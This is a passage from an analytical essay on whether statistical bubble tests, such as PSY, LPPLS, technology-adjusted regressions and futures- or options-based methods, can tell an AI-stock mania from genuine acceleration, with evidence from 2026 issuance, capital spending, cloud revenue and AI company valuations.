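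Pástor and Veronesi described the two versions as very similar, but for the version with free timing they reported the ratio of market value to book value, not the price. That ratio rises and then falls. It falls because investors expect unusually high productivity to return towards its long-run average. The price still keeps rising, because book value grows faster than the ratio declines. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the main parameters and found no price bubble with free timing around the usual adoption date. They could produce one with extreme parameters that they consider implausible.

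The historical evidence also fits the crash mechanism poorly. The mechanism implies that prices fall while profitability is still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready found that the profitability of dot-com companies fell along with their share prices. From October 2022 to December 2025, the prices and profitability of AI companies rose together. This is weaker evidence against the model, because the economy may not yet have reached the point at which prices would start to fall. Their data also end before the sell-off of autumn 2026. If AI profits keep growing while share prices fall, the mechanism will look more plausible, although tougher regulation or higher interest rates could produce the same pattern.

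Gutierrez and Ready dispute the explanation of the crash, but share prices rise in both versions of the model when a technology succeeds. A bubble test can therefore raise a false alarm during the rise, whichever side is right.

Rational investors don't make predictable mistakes, though, so a long climb in prices requires a run of unexpectedly good news. Such runs are uncommon among new technologies but normal among those that become famous successes, so an analyst who tests only the famous ones will find accelerating prices more often than chance would suggest. Alternatively, investors may underestimate a technology year after year. Each correction then raises the price, and the acceleration comes from excessive caution instead of mania.

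### When cash flows themselves grow faster than exponentially

The log-periodic model, LPPLS, treats faster-than-exponential price growth as a sign of instability. This makes sense if fundamental value can grow at most exponentially. But if output or revenue can also grow faster than exponentially for a time, the same price curve no longer implies a growing risk of a crash.

Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to its size, perhaps because it reinvests its revenue in improving its own technology. It starts with revenue of $1 billion and grows at 10% a year. At $2 billion it grows at 20%, and at $4 billion at 40%. Revenue takes five years to double the first time, then two and a half years, then fifteen months. In the formula, revenue becomes infinite after ten years. This is a critical time like the one in LPPLS, but it comes from production rather than imitation among traders.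 In reality, the company would run out of something first, such as customers, electricity or chips.

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, examines whether progress in computing and AI could sharply accelerate growth across a whole economy. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus identifies the key question as how easily capital, such as computers, can replace labour. If the two are easy to substitute, the supply of workers no longer limits growth.

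The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of the simulations, in which labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. This elasticity measures how easily capital can replace labour, and a value above one means that capital's share of income rises as capital becomes more productive. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

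In a simplified calculation with a fixed amount of capital, output grows at capital's share of income times 10%, or 3% a year when that share is 30%. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises by about 2% a year, so capital's share reaches 60% after roughly 63 years, and growth is then 6%. Reinvesting part of the extra output would speed this up, but the acceleration can still be too slow to explain why a share price soars within three or four years.

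Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an economy is approaching such a singularity. For example, productivity growth should be accelerating, and capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%. Four of the six predictions failed, according to *Failed Singularity Model*. Productivity growth was slowing, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* interprets this as not before 2100.

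Nordhaus's data predate the AI boom, so they can't rule out a change since then. Newer measures of AI progress provide more direct evidence on that question. The tests also cover the whole economy, and a single company or industry can accelerate for years while total output grows slowly, as suppliers of AI chips may have done. It can't keep accelerating indefinitely, because its customers' spending would have to outgrow their incomes.

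Accelerating revenue doesn't by itself justify an accelerating share price. If investors foresee the acceleration and require a constant return of 8%, they bid the price up at once, and it can then rise by no more than 8% a year on average. The price can keep rising faster than that only if good surprises recur, discount rates fall, or there is a risk of collapse that has not yet materialised. That risk could come from a bubble or from a real technology whose prospects might collapse.

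The oscillations in LPPLS might help tell these cases apart, since Nordhaus's growth model doesn't produce waves that quicken towards a critical time. But a consistent LPPLS curve allows only very small waves, which ordinary price movements can easily hide. Without clear waves, the only remaining evidence is the acceleration, which either a bubble or a run of good news about technology can produce.

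## Can technology be removed from prices before testing?

If a real technology can set off PSY without a bubble, an obvious remedy is to estimate how much of the price the technology explains, subtract that part and test the rest. The Dallas Fed did something similar for housing by testing the part of the price-to-rent ratio that fundamentals could not explain. Chen and colleagues built a technology-adjusted test on this idea and applied it to the dot-com and AI booms.

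### How the adjustment works

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a training period that seems free of bubbles. Prices in that period should equal fundamental value plus temporary noise.
2. For that period, regress the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq on three measures of technology: investment in information technology (IT), productivity and the number of patents granted.
3. Keep the coefficients fixed and apply them to later values of the three measures. This gives a fitted value for each later month, which estimates what the index would be worth without a bubble.
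4. Subtract the fitted value from the actual log price.
5. Run PSY on the gap.

In symbols,

gapₜ = pₜ − (a + β₁ × ITₜ + β₂ × productivityₜ + β₃ × patentsₜ)

where IT investment and patents are in logarithms. IT investment stands for the adoption of technology, patents for invention, and productivity for the gains that companies have already achieved.

The method works well in simulations where the analyst knows the technology's true contribution, but no real analyst knows it. For the technology with a 15% peak, subtracting that contribution cuts the false-alarm rate for detrended prices from 93% to 4.5%.

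The adjustment can also delay a correct alarm. In Chen and colleagues' example with both a technology and a bubble, ordinary PSY raised its alarm too early, but the adjusted test does not raise one until the bubble is 84 periods old and about to collapse. Without its random shocks, the bubble would by then have raised the price to more than 200 times fundamental value.

### The dot-com boom

For the dot-com boom, Chen and colleagues trained the regression on data from 1975–1990. A 10% rise in IT investment was associated with a 4.4% rise in the Nasdaq. Patents also had a clear positive effect, but productivity did not. The fitted value followed the Nasdaq closely from 1995 to 1997, but from about 1998 the index pulled away from it.

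The PSY test gave a statistic of 1.952 for the gap, just above the 10% critical value of 1.918 but below the 5% value of 2.175. It dated the explosive episode from December 1999 to March 2000, a month later than the ordinary test did. This fits a plausible account in which technology justified much of the boom and speculation took over near the end, but the result depends on details of the regression.

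| Version of the test | Statistic | 10% critical value | Alarm at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1.952 | 1.918 | Yes |
| With economic controls added | 2.491 | 1.918 | Yes |
| Using changes instead of levels | 2.174 | 1.930 | Yes |
| Training on 1975–1988 | 1.861 | 1.918 | No |
| Training on 1975–1992 | 1.596 | 1.918 | No |
| Technology data lagged three months | 1.896 | 1.918 | No |
| Technology data lagged six months | 1.487 | 1.930 | No |
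| Without patents | 1.723 | 1.903 | No |
| Without IT investment | 0.613 | 1.918 | No |

In the last row, the statistic falls by more than two-thirds when IT investment is left out, even though omitting a measure of technology should leave more of the boom in the gap. Dropping IT investment also changes the remaining coefficients, so the explosiveness of the gap may reflect how the regression attributes price movements to its variables as much as speculation.

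The critical value is also uncertain. An appendix compares the same statistic of 1.952 with a 10% critical value of 1.745. At that value, training periods ending in January 1989 and January 1992 also produce alarms, with statistics of 1.864 and 1.792, though they don't at the critical value used in the main results.

### The AI boom

For the AI boom, Chen and colleagues trained the regression on 2006–2019 and projected it over 2020–2025. The test statistic for the gap between the Nasdaq and its fitted value was −0.275, far below the 10% critical value of 1.810, so the test detected no explosive behaviour beyond what technology could explain. Taken literally, the regression implies that the index was undervalued for most of the boom. It averaged 17% below its fitted value and peaked at only 4% above it, in July 2023.

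This result is much less informative than it looks. The ordinary test had found no AI-era episode in the index either, so the adjustment had none to remove.

Chen and colleagues recommend that regulators run both tests and lean towards a technological explanation when only the ordinary test signals a bubble. They present the AI boom as an example, but it doesn't fit the rule. A fair comparison would run the ordinary test on the same 2006–2025 data as the adjusted one, which they don't report doing. Using those data would shorten the ordinary test's minimum window from 50 months to about 30, short enough to examine the rally without the market's fall in 2022.

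A placebo check by Chen and colleagues suggests that the choice of technology measures hardly matters here. When they replaced all three with an index of consumer sentiment, the statistic was −0.223, almost the same as before. The test also gave no alarm with industrial production or an index of expected market volatility. They say this is to be expected when the data contain no explosive behaviour to begin with. That is reasonable, but it also means the AI result can't show that technology accounts for the rally.

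One version of the AI test, which added economic and financial controls, did raise an alarm. Its statistic was 2.060, above the 10% critical value of 1.992. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise from the extra variables, but when a similar change to the dot-com test raised an alarm, they counted it as further confirmation. The AI alarm may not concern the AI years, since its critical value is close to the one for the full record since 1975.

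### When a bubble raises its own fundamentals

The adjustment assumes that a bubble doesn't affect the technology measures. But high share prices make it easier for companies to raise money, and they may spend it on data centres, research and patents. A bubble would then raise the estimate of fundamental value that the analyst subtracts from the price.

A simplified version with one technology measure shows how this works. Suppose a bubble of size b raises the logarithm of IT investment by g × b. If the regression coefficient on IT investment is β, the fitted value rises by βgb. The actual price rises by b, so the gap becomes

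gap = noise + b − βgb = noise + (1 − βg)b

Only a share 1 − βg of the bubble remains for PSY to detect. The table gives this share for both applications, using their IT coefficients of 0.456 for the dot-com boom and 2.141 for the AI boom.

| Rise in IT investment caused by a 10% overpricing | Bubble left in the gap, dot-com | Bubble left in the gap, AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% | 79% |
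| 2.5% | 89% | 46% |
| 4.7% | 79% | About 0% |

The AI version is nearly five times as sensitive to this feedback. Its fitted value also depends heavily on the investment surge whose soundness is in dispute. With a coefficient of 2.141, a 50% rise in real IT investment lifts the fitted value of the Nasdaq by 138%, even if the new data centres never earn back their cost. With the dot-com coefficient, the same rise would lift it by 20%.

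Chen and colleagues derive a general version of this formula and show that if βg lies between zero and one, feedback can only shrink the bubble in the gap. An alarm is therefore robust to feedback, but the absence of an alarm only limits how much explosive behaviour remains after the adjustment. So they treat their AI result as a bound, not as proof that there was no speculation.

The rule is sound but covers only feedback. The dot-com alarm could still come from a poor choice of training period or from fundamentals missing from the regression. Wang and Chen make the same point about valuation models in general, whose estimates of fundamental value may leave out growth options, intangible assets or network effects. The bound for AI is also unquantified, so a regulator can't use it to tell whether the Nasdaq could have been 10% or 50% overpriced.

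Shrinking a bubble makes it harder to detect only because the noise around it stays the same size. Halving the whole series would leave the ADF statistic unchanged. If βg were well above one, the gap would fall faster and faster, and PSY would flag that too. A large bubble is therefore hardest to detect when feedback almost exactly cancels it. With the AI coefficient, that happens when a 10% overpricing raises IT investment by 4% to 5%.

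Using older technology data gives little protection. If a bubble grows by 2% a month, it was already 89% of its current size six months ago, so a six-month lag removes only about a tenth of the feedback.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether past share returns helped predict the technology measures. They found no sign of this in 2023–2025, but they had at most 35 months of data, too few to detect a slow effect. In calmer years, returns did help predict productivity.

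### Is there a stable relationship to project?

Projecting the fitted value forward makes sense only if prices and technology had a stable long-run relationship in the training period. Economists call such series cointegrated, meaning that each can wander but the gap between them keeps returning to its average. Unrelated series that both trend upwards can also fit each other closely, so the fact that the AI-era regression explained 91% of the variation in prices is not, on its own, evidence of a real relationship.

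To test for cointegration, Chen and colleagues ran an ADF test on the gap in the training period, this time looking for a large negative value. They obtained −2.67, compared it with a 1% critical value of −2.58, and concluded that the series were cointegrated.

That critical value is wrong here because it applies to a series that the analyst observes directly. This gap comes from a regression whose coefficients are fitted to make the gap small, so it tends to look stationary even when the series are unrelated, much as in Grobys's log-periodic fits. Standard tables for three regressors and a constant give critical values of about −3.8 at the 10% level, −4.1 at 5% and −4.6 at 1%, so −2.67 isn't significant even at the 10% level.

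This removes the main statistical support for the AI projection, although it doesn't prove that prices and technology are unrelated, because 14 years is a short record for series that move slowly. The fitted value may be an arbitrary combination of trending series, in which case the gap doesn't measure overpricing and −0.275 is little evidence for or against a bubble. The version that uses changes instead of levels avoids this problem because it doesn't require cointegration. It also found no explosive behaviour, with a statistic of 1.652 against a 10% critical value of 1.996, but feedback could still affect the result.

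Chen and colleagues report that their coefficients are unstable. A test devised by the econometrician Bruce Hansen rejects constant coefficients in both applications, with statistics of 1.845 for the dot-com regression and 3.994 for the AI regression, against a 1% critical value of 1.160. The coefficient on IT investment ranges from 0.35 to 2.65, and the coefficient on patents from −0.16 to 1.19, depending on when the AI training period ends.

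They therefore interpret the coefficients as averages over a changing relationship. They also point out that none of 121 training periods produced an AI alarm, so they are unlikely to have reached their result by choosing a convenient period. But if such different coefficients all lead to the same result, the technology adjustment probably has little effect on it.

The critical values for PSY also bias the test towards finding no bubble. They come from simulated random walks, but the regression keeps the gap close to zero in the training years, which lowers the statistic. Simulating the whole procedure, including the regression, would give more suitable critical values.

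### Nvidia, Tesla and the other stocks

For individual companies, Chen and colleagues replaced the economy-wide measures with each company's inflation-adjusted revenue and research spending per share. They again trained the regressions on data from 2006–2019. The 10% critical values are between 1.74 and 1.96.

| Company | Ordinary PSY | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.155 (alarm) | 1.531 |
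| Microsoft | 2.522 (alarm) | 0.605 |
| Alphabet | 1.894 (alarm) | 0.633 |
| Tesla | 2.817 (alarm) | 4.696 (alarm) |
| Apple | 1.793 | 2.317 (alarm) |
| Meta | 1.455 | −0.052 |
| Amazon | 1.374 | −0.445 |

Nvidia's result is more informative than the Nasdaq's because ordinary PSY did flag Nvidia in the AI era, from January 2024 to the end of the data in early 2026. After the adjustment, only minor episodes in 2016–2017 remained. The growth in Nvidia's revenue and research spending was therefore enough to account for the explosive rise in its price, given how they had moved with the price before 2020.

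This supports genuine acceleration, but feedback could still reach Nvidia through its customers. If mania is driving them to build too many data centres, their extra orders raise Nvidia's revenue and make its share price look justified.

The alarms for Tesla and Apple are weak evidence about the AI boom. Tesla's came in 2020–2021, during the enthusiasm for electric vehicles, and Sarkar and Wells also found a Tesla bubble from June 2020 to March 2021. Apple's came in the early to mid-2000s, mostly before the training period, and the regression for Apple explained only 41% of the variation in its price.

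The adjustment also relies on the test it is meant to correct. Before training on each company's data, Chen and colleagues removed the months that ordinary PSY had flagged, including 34 of Nvidia's 168. But their main argument is that PSY often flags technological growth as a bubble. If it did so here, they removed some of the months that best show how prices respond to technology.

### Futures prices and forecasts

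Another approach uses market forecasts instead of estimating fundamental value. In *Testing for Speculative Bubbles using Spot and Forward Prices*, Pavlidis, Paya and Peel compare the price that a forward or futures contract fixes today for later delivery with the actual price on the delivery date.

The reasoning is the same as for households' forecasts of house prices: the futures price allows for a crash, so the actual price exceeds it for as long as a bubble survives. If r is the bubble's average growth rate and q its chance of surviving each period, then after n periods without a crash

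actual price − futures price = (1 + r)ⁿ × (1/qⁿ − 1) × bubble + forecast errors

With r = 5%, q = 0.7 and one period, the difference is 45% of the bubble. This difference grows explosively with the bubble, so the analyst can run PSY on it. Predictable growth in fundamental value appears in both prices and cancels out, even if it is explosive. This is an advantage over the technology adjustment, which has to estimate that growth.

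PSY tends to miss short bubbles in this difference, partly because the difference is stationary when there is no bubble. Pavlidis and colleagues therefore also regress the difference on the gap between the futures price and today's price, using a moving window. The slope should be zero without a bubble, but it would be 9 in the example above. In simulations, this regression detected some short bubbles about 60 percentage points more often than PSY.

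They found bubbles in the German mark in July and August 1922 and again in the summer of 1923, during Germany's hyperinflation. They found none in the pound-dollar exchange rate in recent decades. They also found bubbles in the S&P 500, though the evidence was somewhat weaker than in tests based on observed fundamentals.

The method fails when investors fear a sudden change in fundamentals that doesn't happen, a situation economists call a peso problem. Pavlidis and colleagues require that errors in forecasting fundamentals do not grow exponentially. A promising technology that might fail can violate this condition. Futures prices reflect the risk of failure, so each month the technology doesn't fail, the price turns out higher than forecast, and the difference grows as hopes grow. The test could then signal a bubble in AI shares when there is none.

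Share futures also aren't independent forecasts. An investor can borrow money, buy the share today and hold it, so arbitrage ties the futures price to today's price plus interest minus dividends. If a share costs $100, interest is 4% and the dividend is $1, a one-year futures price will be about $103 whatever investors expect. The difference between the share's actual price a year later and that futures price is its return above interest. The test can be run on the Nasdaq or any large listed AI company, but it shows only whether those returns keep growing. It can't cover private companies, and Anthropic's shares have traded for too short a time.

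Surveys can provide a more independent forecast. *Using Market Expectations to Test for Speculative Bubbles in the Crude Oil Market* applies the same method to oil prices, using three- and 12-month forecasts from a commercial survey. For AI shares, the closest equivalent is the 12-month price targets that stock analysts publish. However, a target usually describes the outcome an analyst considers most likely, not an average that allows for a crash. If analysts ignore the risk of a crash, prices may never exceed their targets while a bubble lasts, and the test will miss it. If analysts are slow to respond to good news, the test may falsely indicate a bubble, as could happen with households' forecasts of house prices.

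### Options prices

Options allow a test that needs no price history. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and a call option gives the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A put can never pay more than its fixed price, but a call's payoff has no upper limit. According to the theory behind this test, a bubble therefore affects the price of calls but not of puts.

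*Testing for Asset Price Bubbles using Options Data* (Fusari, Jarrow and Lamichhane, 2020) fits a flexible model of the share price to puts and uses it to calculate what calls should cost. If actual calls cost more, the excess measures the bubble. In data from 2014 to 2018, the paper finds no significant bubbles in the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, but frequent ones in Amazon and Facebook. The method also detected the dot-com bubble and the surge in shares of the video-game retailer GameStop in December 2020 and January 2021.

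An analyst could apply this test to any AI company whose options trade actively, including one that listed recently. But it detects a different kind of bubble from the one PSY is designed to detect. The options test compares today's price with the discounted average of possible prices on a later date, adjusted for risk. An ordinary rational bubble is expected to grow at the required return, so both sides of the comparison include it and the test does not detect it. The test could therefore miss a mania in which investors count entirely on resale at a higher price.

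Fusari and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of bubble are distinct. In their theory, a bubble exists when volatility rises faster than the price, so a steep price rise alone isn't enough. They found no significant bubble while Amazon's shares rose by more than 140% between early 2016 and late 2017. A more recent paper by Robert Jarrow and Simon Kwok, summarized in The Capital Spectator's *Bubble Beliefs*, connects the two kinds through the extra return investors demand for risk.

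*Inferring financial bubbles from option data* (Jarrow and Kwok, 2021) estimates fundamental value without a detailed model of the share price. It uses options to buy or sell at many different fixed prices to work out how likely investors consider each future share price, after adjusting for risk. The discounted average of those future prices is the estimate of fundamental value. The estimate is a range because options don't cover every possible price. The paper found strong evidence of bubbles in the S&P 500 between 1996 and 2015, according to the University of Sydney's *How to predict a stock market bubble in real time* (2021).

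Their latest version, which The Capital Spectator's *Daily Archives* (2026) summarises, sets a lower limit on the bubble from the mismatch between puts and calls, and an upper limit from the cheapest call whose fixed price is above the share price. If the cheapest such call on a $200 share costs 10 cents, the bubble would be at most about 10 cents, or 0.05% of the price. A positive result could therefore indicate far less overpricing than people fear in AI shares.

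Jarrow and Kwok attribute the mismatch between puts and calls to limits on short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The mismatch may therefore partly measure how hard a share is to borrow. The theory also assumes that investors can trade continuously. *Asset price bubbles under model uncertainty and short-sale constraints* (2025) explains that this kind of bubble can't exist if trading takes place only at separate moments.

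## What evidence beyond price patterns could decide?

Mania and genuine acceleration can produce the same price pattern, but they differ in who sells shares, where profits come from and what investors expect of the wider economy. Evidence on these points is most useful when it doesn't depend on share prices.

### How often do steep run-ups end in a crash?

A fair base rate for crashes has to include booms that ended well, which histories of bubbles tend to leave out. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) collected every US industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups, of which 21 crashed, meaning that prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. Outside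 the US, 53 of 107 run-ups crashed.

| Rise over two years | US industries that then crashed | Industries elsewhere that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any (all industries and periods) | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

A steep rise therefore makes a crash much more likely, but it doesn't make shares a bad investment on average. The US industries that crashed lost 42% over the two years and the others gained 46%, so the average return was about zero. Even the industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before crashing, so selling early was costly, as it was for investors who acted on the dot-com alarms.

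Run-ups that ended in crashes more often came with rising volatility, heavy share issuance, larger gains among newer companies and a rising price-earnings ratio for the whole market. They were also more abrupt, with more of the gain coming in the final months. Sales growth did not separate the US crashes from the other run-ups, although it had some predictive value abroad. This weakens the common defence of AI shares that sales are growing quickly.

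The sample is effectively smaller than 40, since four of the run-ups belonged to the dot-com boom and another four to the 1929 boom. A crash also doesn't prove mania because, as Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge, investors may raise their valuations on good news and lower them when they learn something disappointing.

The AI boom has only some of the warning features. The Nasdaq has risen far too slowly to qualify as a run-up, so the base rate applies at most to narrower groups such as chipmakers. Seven established companies produced most of the market's gains up to late 2025, which is unlike the typical pattern before a crash. But returns have been more extreme in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*, reports that the memory-chip maker Micron rose 87.8% in May alone. The dispersion of returns, which measures how much individual shares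 diverge, was 15.6% that month, compared with an average of 7.6% since 1995. In that period it has been higher only in December 1999 and February 2000.

### Who is selling shares?

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, diagnoses bubbles with a checklist he calls the "four horsemen of the bubble apocalypse". Acadian Asset Management's *We are Not in an AI Bubble* gives the criteria:

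1. Overvaluation: prices are unreasonably high by historical norms and expert opinion.
2. Bubble beliefs: unusually many people say that prices are too high but likely to rise further.
3. Issuance: companies sell unusually many new shares and buy back unusually few.
4. Inflows: unusually many new participants enter the market.

Investors' belief that they are in a bubble is the evidence closest to the definition of mania, because people who hold a share they think is overpriced must be counting on reselling it. Share issuance is easier to measure. Lamont argues that managers know what their company is worth, so they sell shares when the price is too high and buy them back when it is too low.

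Fortune (2026) reported that at the start of 2026 Lamont saw every sign except issuance, because US companies had bought back about $1 trillion of shares in a year. But *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him in November as saying "I think we basically have all four horsemen now". By Lamont's count, US companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the year to 12 November, after net buybacks of $69 billion the year before.

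However, $2.2 trillion of that comes from SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that went public in June. Lamont counts a newly listed company at its full market value, but SpaceX raised only $85.7 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Most of its owners' stake never changed hands, so the $2.2 trillion is poor evidence that insiders were selling. Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity* puts net issuance at 3.1% of the market's value, below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. If SpaceX counted only for the cash it raised, the figure would be about 0.4%. Anthropic's listing will push Lamont's measure above its 2021 peak, but only because the measure will include that company's full market value too.

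The rest of the change is more informative. According to Lamont's figures, the Magnificent Seven bought back a net $144 billion of shares in the year to November 2024 but issued a net $276 billion over the latest 12 months. Excluding SpaceX, the whole market issued a net $192 billion over those 12 months, so the remaining companies together still bought back a net $84 billion.

In a mania, companies of all kinds should be selling shares to take advantage of high prices. If the acceleration is genuine, the sellers should mainly be companies with data centres to pay for, and so far they are. Meta, for example, plans to raise nearly $98 billion in shares for AI spending. But companies can also borrow, and managers who thought their shares were cheap would probably do that. Lamont is unsure whether companies are selling because of high prices or because of the AI build-out, and says it could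 be both.

One of the three conditions that would make him certain of a bubble is a successful listing by Anthropic. Its shares opened 34% above the offer price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026) and closed that day 17% above it (The Irish Times, *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble*, 2026), so anyone who bought at the open had lost about 13% by the close. The offering is also an imperfect measure of outside enthusiasm, because Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD had agreed to invest $26 billion in it. At the offer price, that was more than a third of the 825 million shares on sale, and all four companies do business with Anthropic or compete for its orders.

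Another of Lamont's conditions is a wave of small listings, about five a week, as in 2021. This is a better test for a bubble than Anthropic's debut, because small companies with little to build have less reason to sell shares unless prices are high.

### Who is buying, and who is lending?

Mania should draw in new investors who care little about cash flows. Genuine acceleration could also attract newcomers, so a rise in their number proves little without evidence of what they believe. The clearest recent figures cover professionals, who were pulling back from technology shares. In Bank of America's November survey, the share of fund managers holding more technology shares than usual exceeded the share holding fewer by 12 percentage points, down from 37 a month earlier, the largest monthly drop since 2006. This could mean that informed investors are leaving a mania to latecomers, or simply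 that they have become less optimistic about profits.

Amazon and Alphabet have sharply increased their borrowing. Amazon (2026) raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter, compared with $0.7 billion a year earlier. In the same quarter, Alphabet (2026) issued $31.1 billion of notes and bought back no shares, after spending $15.1 billion on buybacks a year earlier. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the start of the year to $125.1 billion by the end of September, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026).

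Companies would borrow to build under either hypothesis, so the terms of their loans are better evidence than the amount. In a credit mania, lenders also finance weak borrowers cheaply. But *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays* (Rijo, 2026) reports that neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, already struggle to borrow. Lenders therefore still seem to distinguish between Amazon and a start-up. That is mild evidence against a credit mania, though lenders also become choosier when a boom is ending.

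### Is revenue catching up with spending?

If the acceleration is genuine, AI revenue should grow fast enough to repay the investment. If it is mania, spending should keep exceeding revenue, with investors covering the difference. The table combines third-quarter results from a Chinese review of the earnings season, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), with the spending plans that Fitzgerald collected.

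| Company | Cloud revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth in a year | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | 39% | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Alphabet | $30.7 billion | 103% | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | No cloud business reported | n/a | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

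Cloud revenue growth is real and has accelerated. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 28% year over year in the first quarter, and Google's grew 63%. Google's cloud business also made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter, up from $6.6 billion in the first. But some of Google's cloud growth came from chip sales, which may not recur the way subscriptions do. Cloud revenue also includes a lot of ordinary computing.

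By a rough calculation, revenue still has to grow to justify the spending. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, the equipment lasts six years, and investors want a 10% return. The equipment must bring in about $168 billion a year after running costs. If it lasts only four years, the figure is $230 billion, and if it lasts ten, $119 billion. The three cloud businesses together took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year before, or $157 billion at an annual rate, before running costs.

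The latest year's growth would not yet pay for the latest year's spending. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, because many of the data centres have not opened and some of the money goes on advertising systems and warehouses. The credit-rating agency S&P Global expects six big spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. If the agency is right, cash flow can't settle the question for another two or three years, since a sound investment and a wasteful one could look the same until then.

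Orders give an earlier indication. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future services, 73% more than a year ago. But orders are good evidence only if the customers can pay. The sceptical blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026) quotes an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the roughly $2.1 trillion in orders at the four largest cloud companies. Both have relied on investors for much of their money, so a fall in their valuations could leave them unable to pay for some of those orders.

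Anthropic's finances offer evidence of both mania and genuine acceleration. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with roughly $4 billion in all of 2025. But it has also committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, about 20 years of revenue at the 2026 rate. Its filing also shows an $80 billion loss, according to *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026), although a headline loss can include accounting charges that use no cash. Sales growth this fast is hard to explain by mania alone, but sales can support the commitments only if they keep growing rapidly for several more years.

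### Profits that come from valuations

Some of the high earnings that investors often cite to defend AI shares are gains on stakes in other AI companies. When a private company raises money at a higher valuation, a shareholder such as Amazon may have to record the increase in its stake's value as profit, even though it has sold nothing.

*Portents Of Doom* quotes Baolian Wang's calculation that such gains at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia totaled $69.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and raised the earnings of the whole S&P 500 by about 12%. The companies' results support most of that total. Alphabet reported a gain of $36.9 billion on its shareholdings and Amazon reported a gain of $16.8 billion on its investment in Anthropic, which leaves about $15 billion for Nvidia. The 12% may be somewhat too high because the gains are before tax.

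Alphabet's gain on shareholdings added $28.7 billion after tax to its net income, or 46% of the total. Its net income rose 81% in a year, but would have risen about 26% without such gains in either year. The effect was larger at Amazon in the second quarter, when it reported $53.4 billion of other income, mainly from Anthropic. That was nearly twice its operating income of $27.5 billion (Amazon, 2026).

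Paper gains on stakes in AI start-ups can make a company's shares look cheaper than they are. A $200 share with earnings of $8 has a price-earnings ratio of 25. If the company's stake in a start-up gains $2 per share on paper, earnings rise to $10 and the ratio falls to 20, although the company has no more cash to pay out. A mania in private AI companies can therefore lower the price-earnings ratios of public companies that own stakes in them, much as a bubble can raise the technology measures in an adjusted test.

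Paper losses can also pull net income down. In the third quarter Alphabet's operating income rose 30%, but its net income fell by about 25%, mainly because of a paper loss on SpaceX. Operating income is a better guide than net income because it excludes these gains and losses. It still depends partly on valuations, though, because AI start-ups pay their cloud bills partly with money from investors.

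### Have prices outrun the news?

Because rational investors price in higher profits as soon as they foresee them, a share should return more than they require only when they learn something new. The present-value formula implies that

return = required return + news about cash flows − news about discount rates + unexpected growth of the bubble

One test is to compare a share's return with the change in its profit forecasts. Suppose a share returns 40% in a year, investors require 8%, and discount rates haven't changed. If analysts have raised their profit forecasts for every future year by 30%, the revisions justify a return of 1.08 × 1.30 − 1, or about 40%, which accounts for the full return. If they have raised them by only 10%, the revisions justify a return of about 19%, and the share price is about 18% higher than it should be on those forecasts. A surviving bubble produces this kind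 of gap because it has to grow faster than the required return.

By this standard, much of the AI boom looks rational. Nvidia's revenue has grown faster than its share price since early 2024. John Higgins of Capital Economics found that the price-earnings ratios of big technology companies had been falling since about October 2025 (Rogelberg 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). By March 2026 they were the lowest since the pandemic, so earnings had risen faster than prices.

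But forecasts can be wrong, and they can follow prices. In June 2026, analysts expected S&P 500 earnings to grow by 20.2% a year over the long term, more than the 18.6% they expected at the 2000 peak. Lamont calculates that since 1985 analysts have predicted growth of about 13% a year on average, while companies have achieved about 7%. After five years, earnings would be 2.5 times as high at 20.2% a year but only 1.4 times as high at 7%, which is 44% below the forecast.

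Higgins suspects that the bubble may be "in the earnings themselves". Comparing share prices with average earnings over the previous ten years supports this concern. *Portents Of Doom* cites strategists at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, who put that ratio at 41.0 in mid-2026, not far below the 44.2 of 2000, even though ratios based on current earnings looked moderate. The two measures differ because earnings have recently risen far above their trend. The ten-year ratio overstates the danger if that rise lasts, but if earnings fall back, the danger is greater than current earnings suggest.

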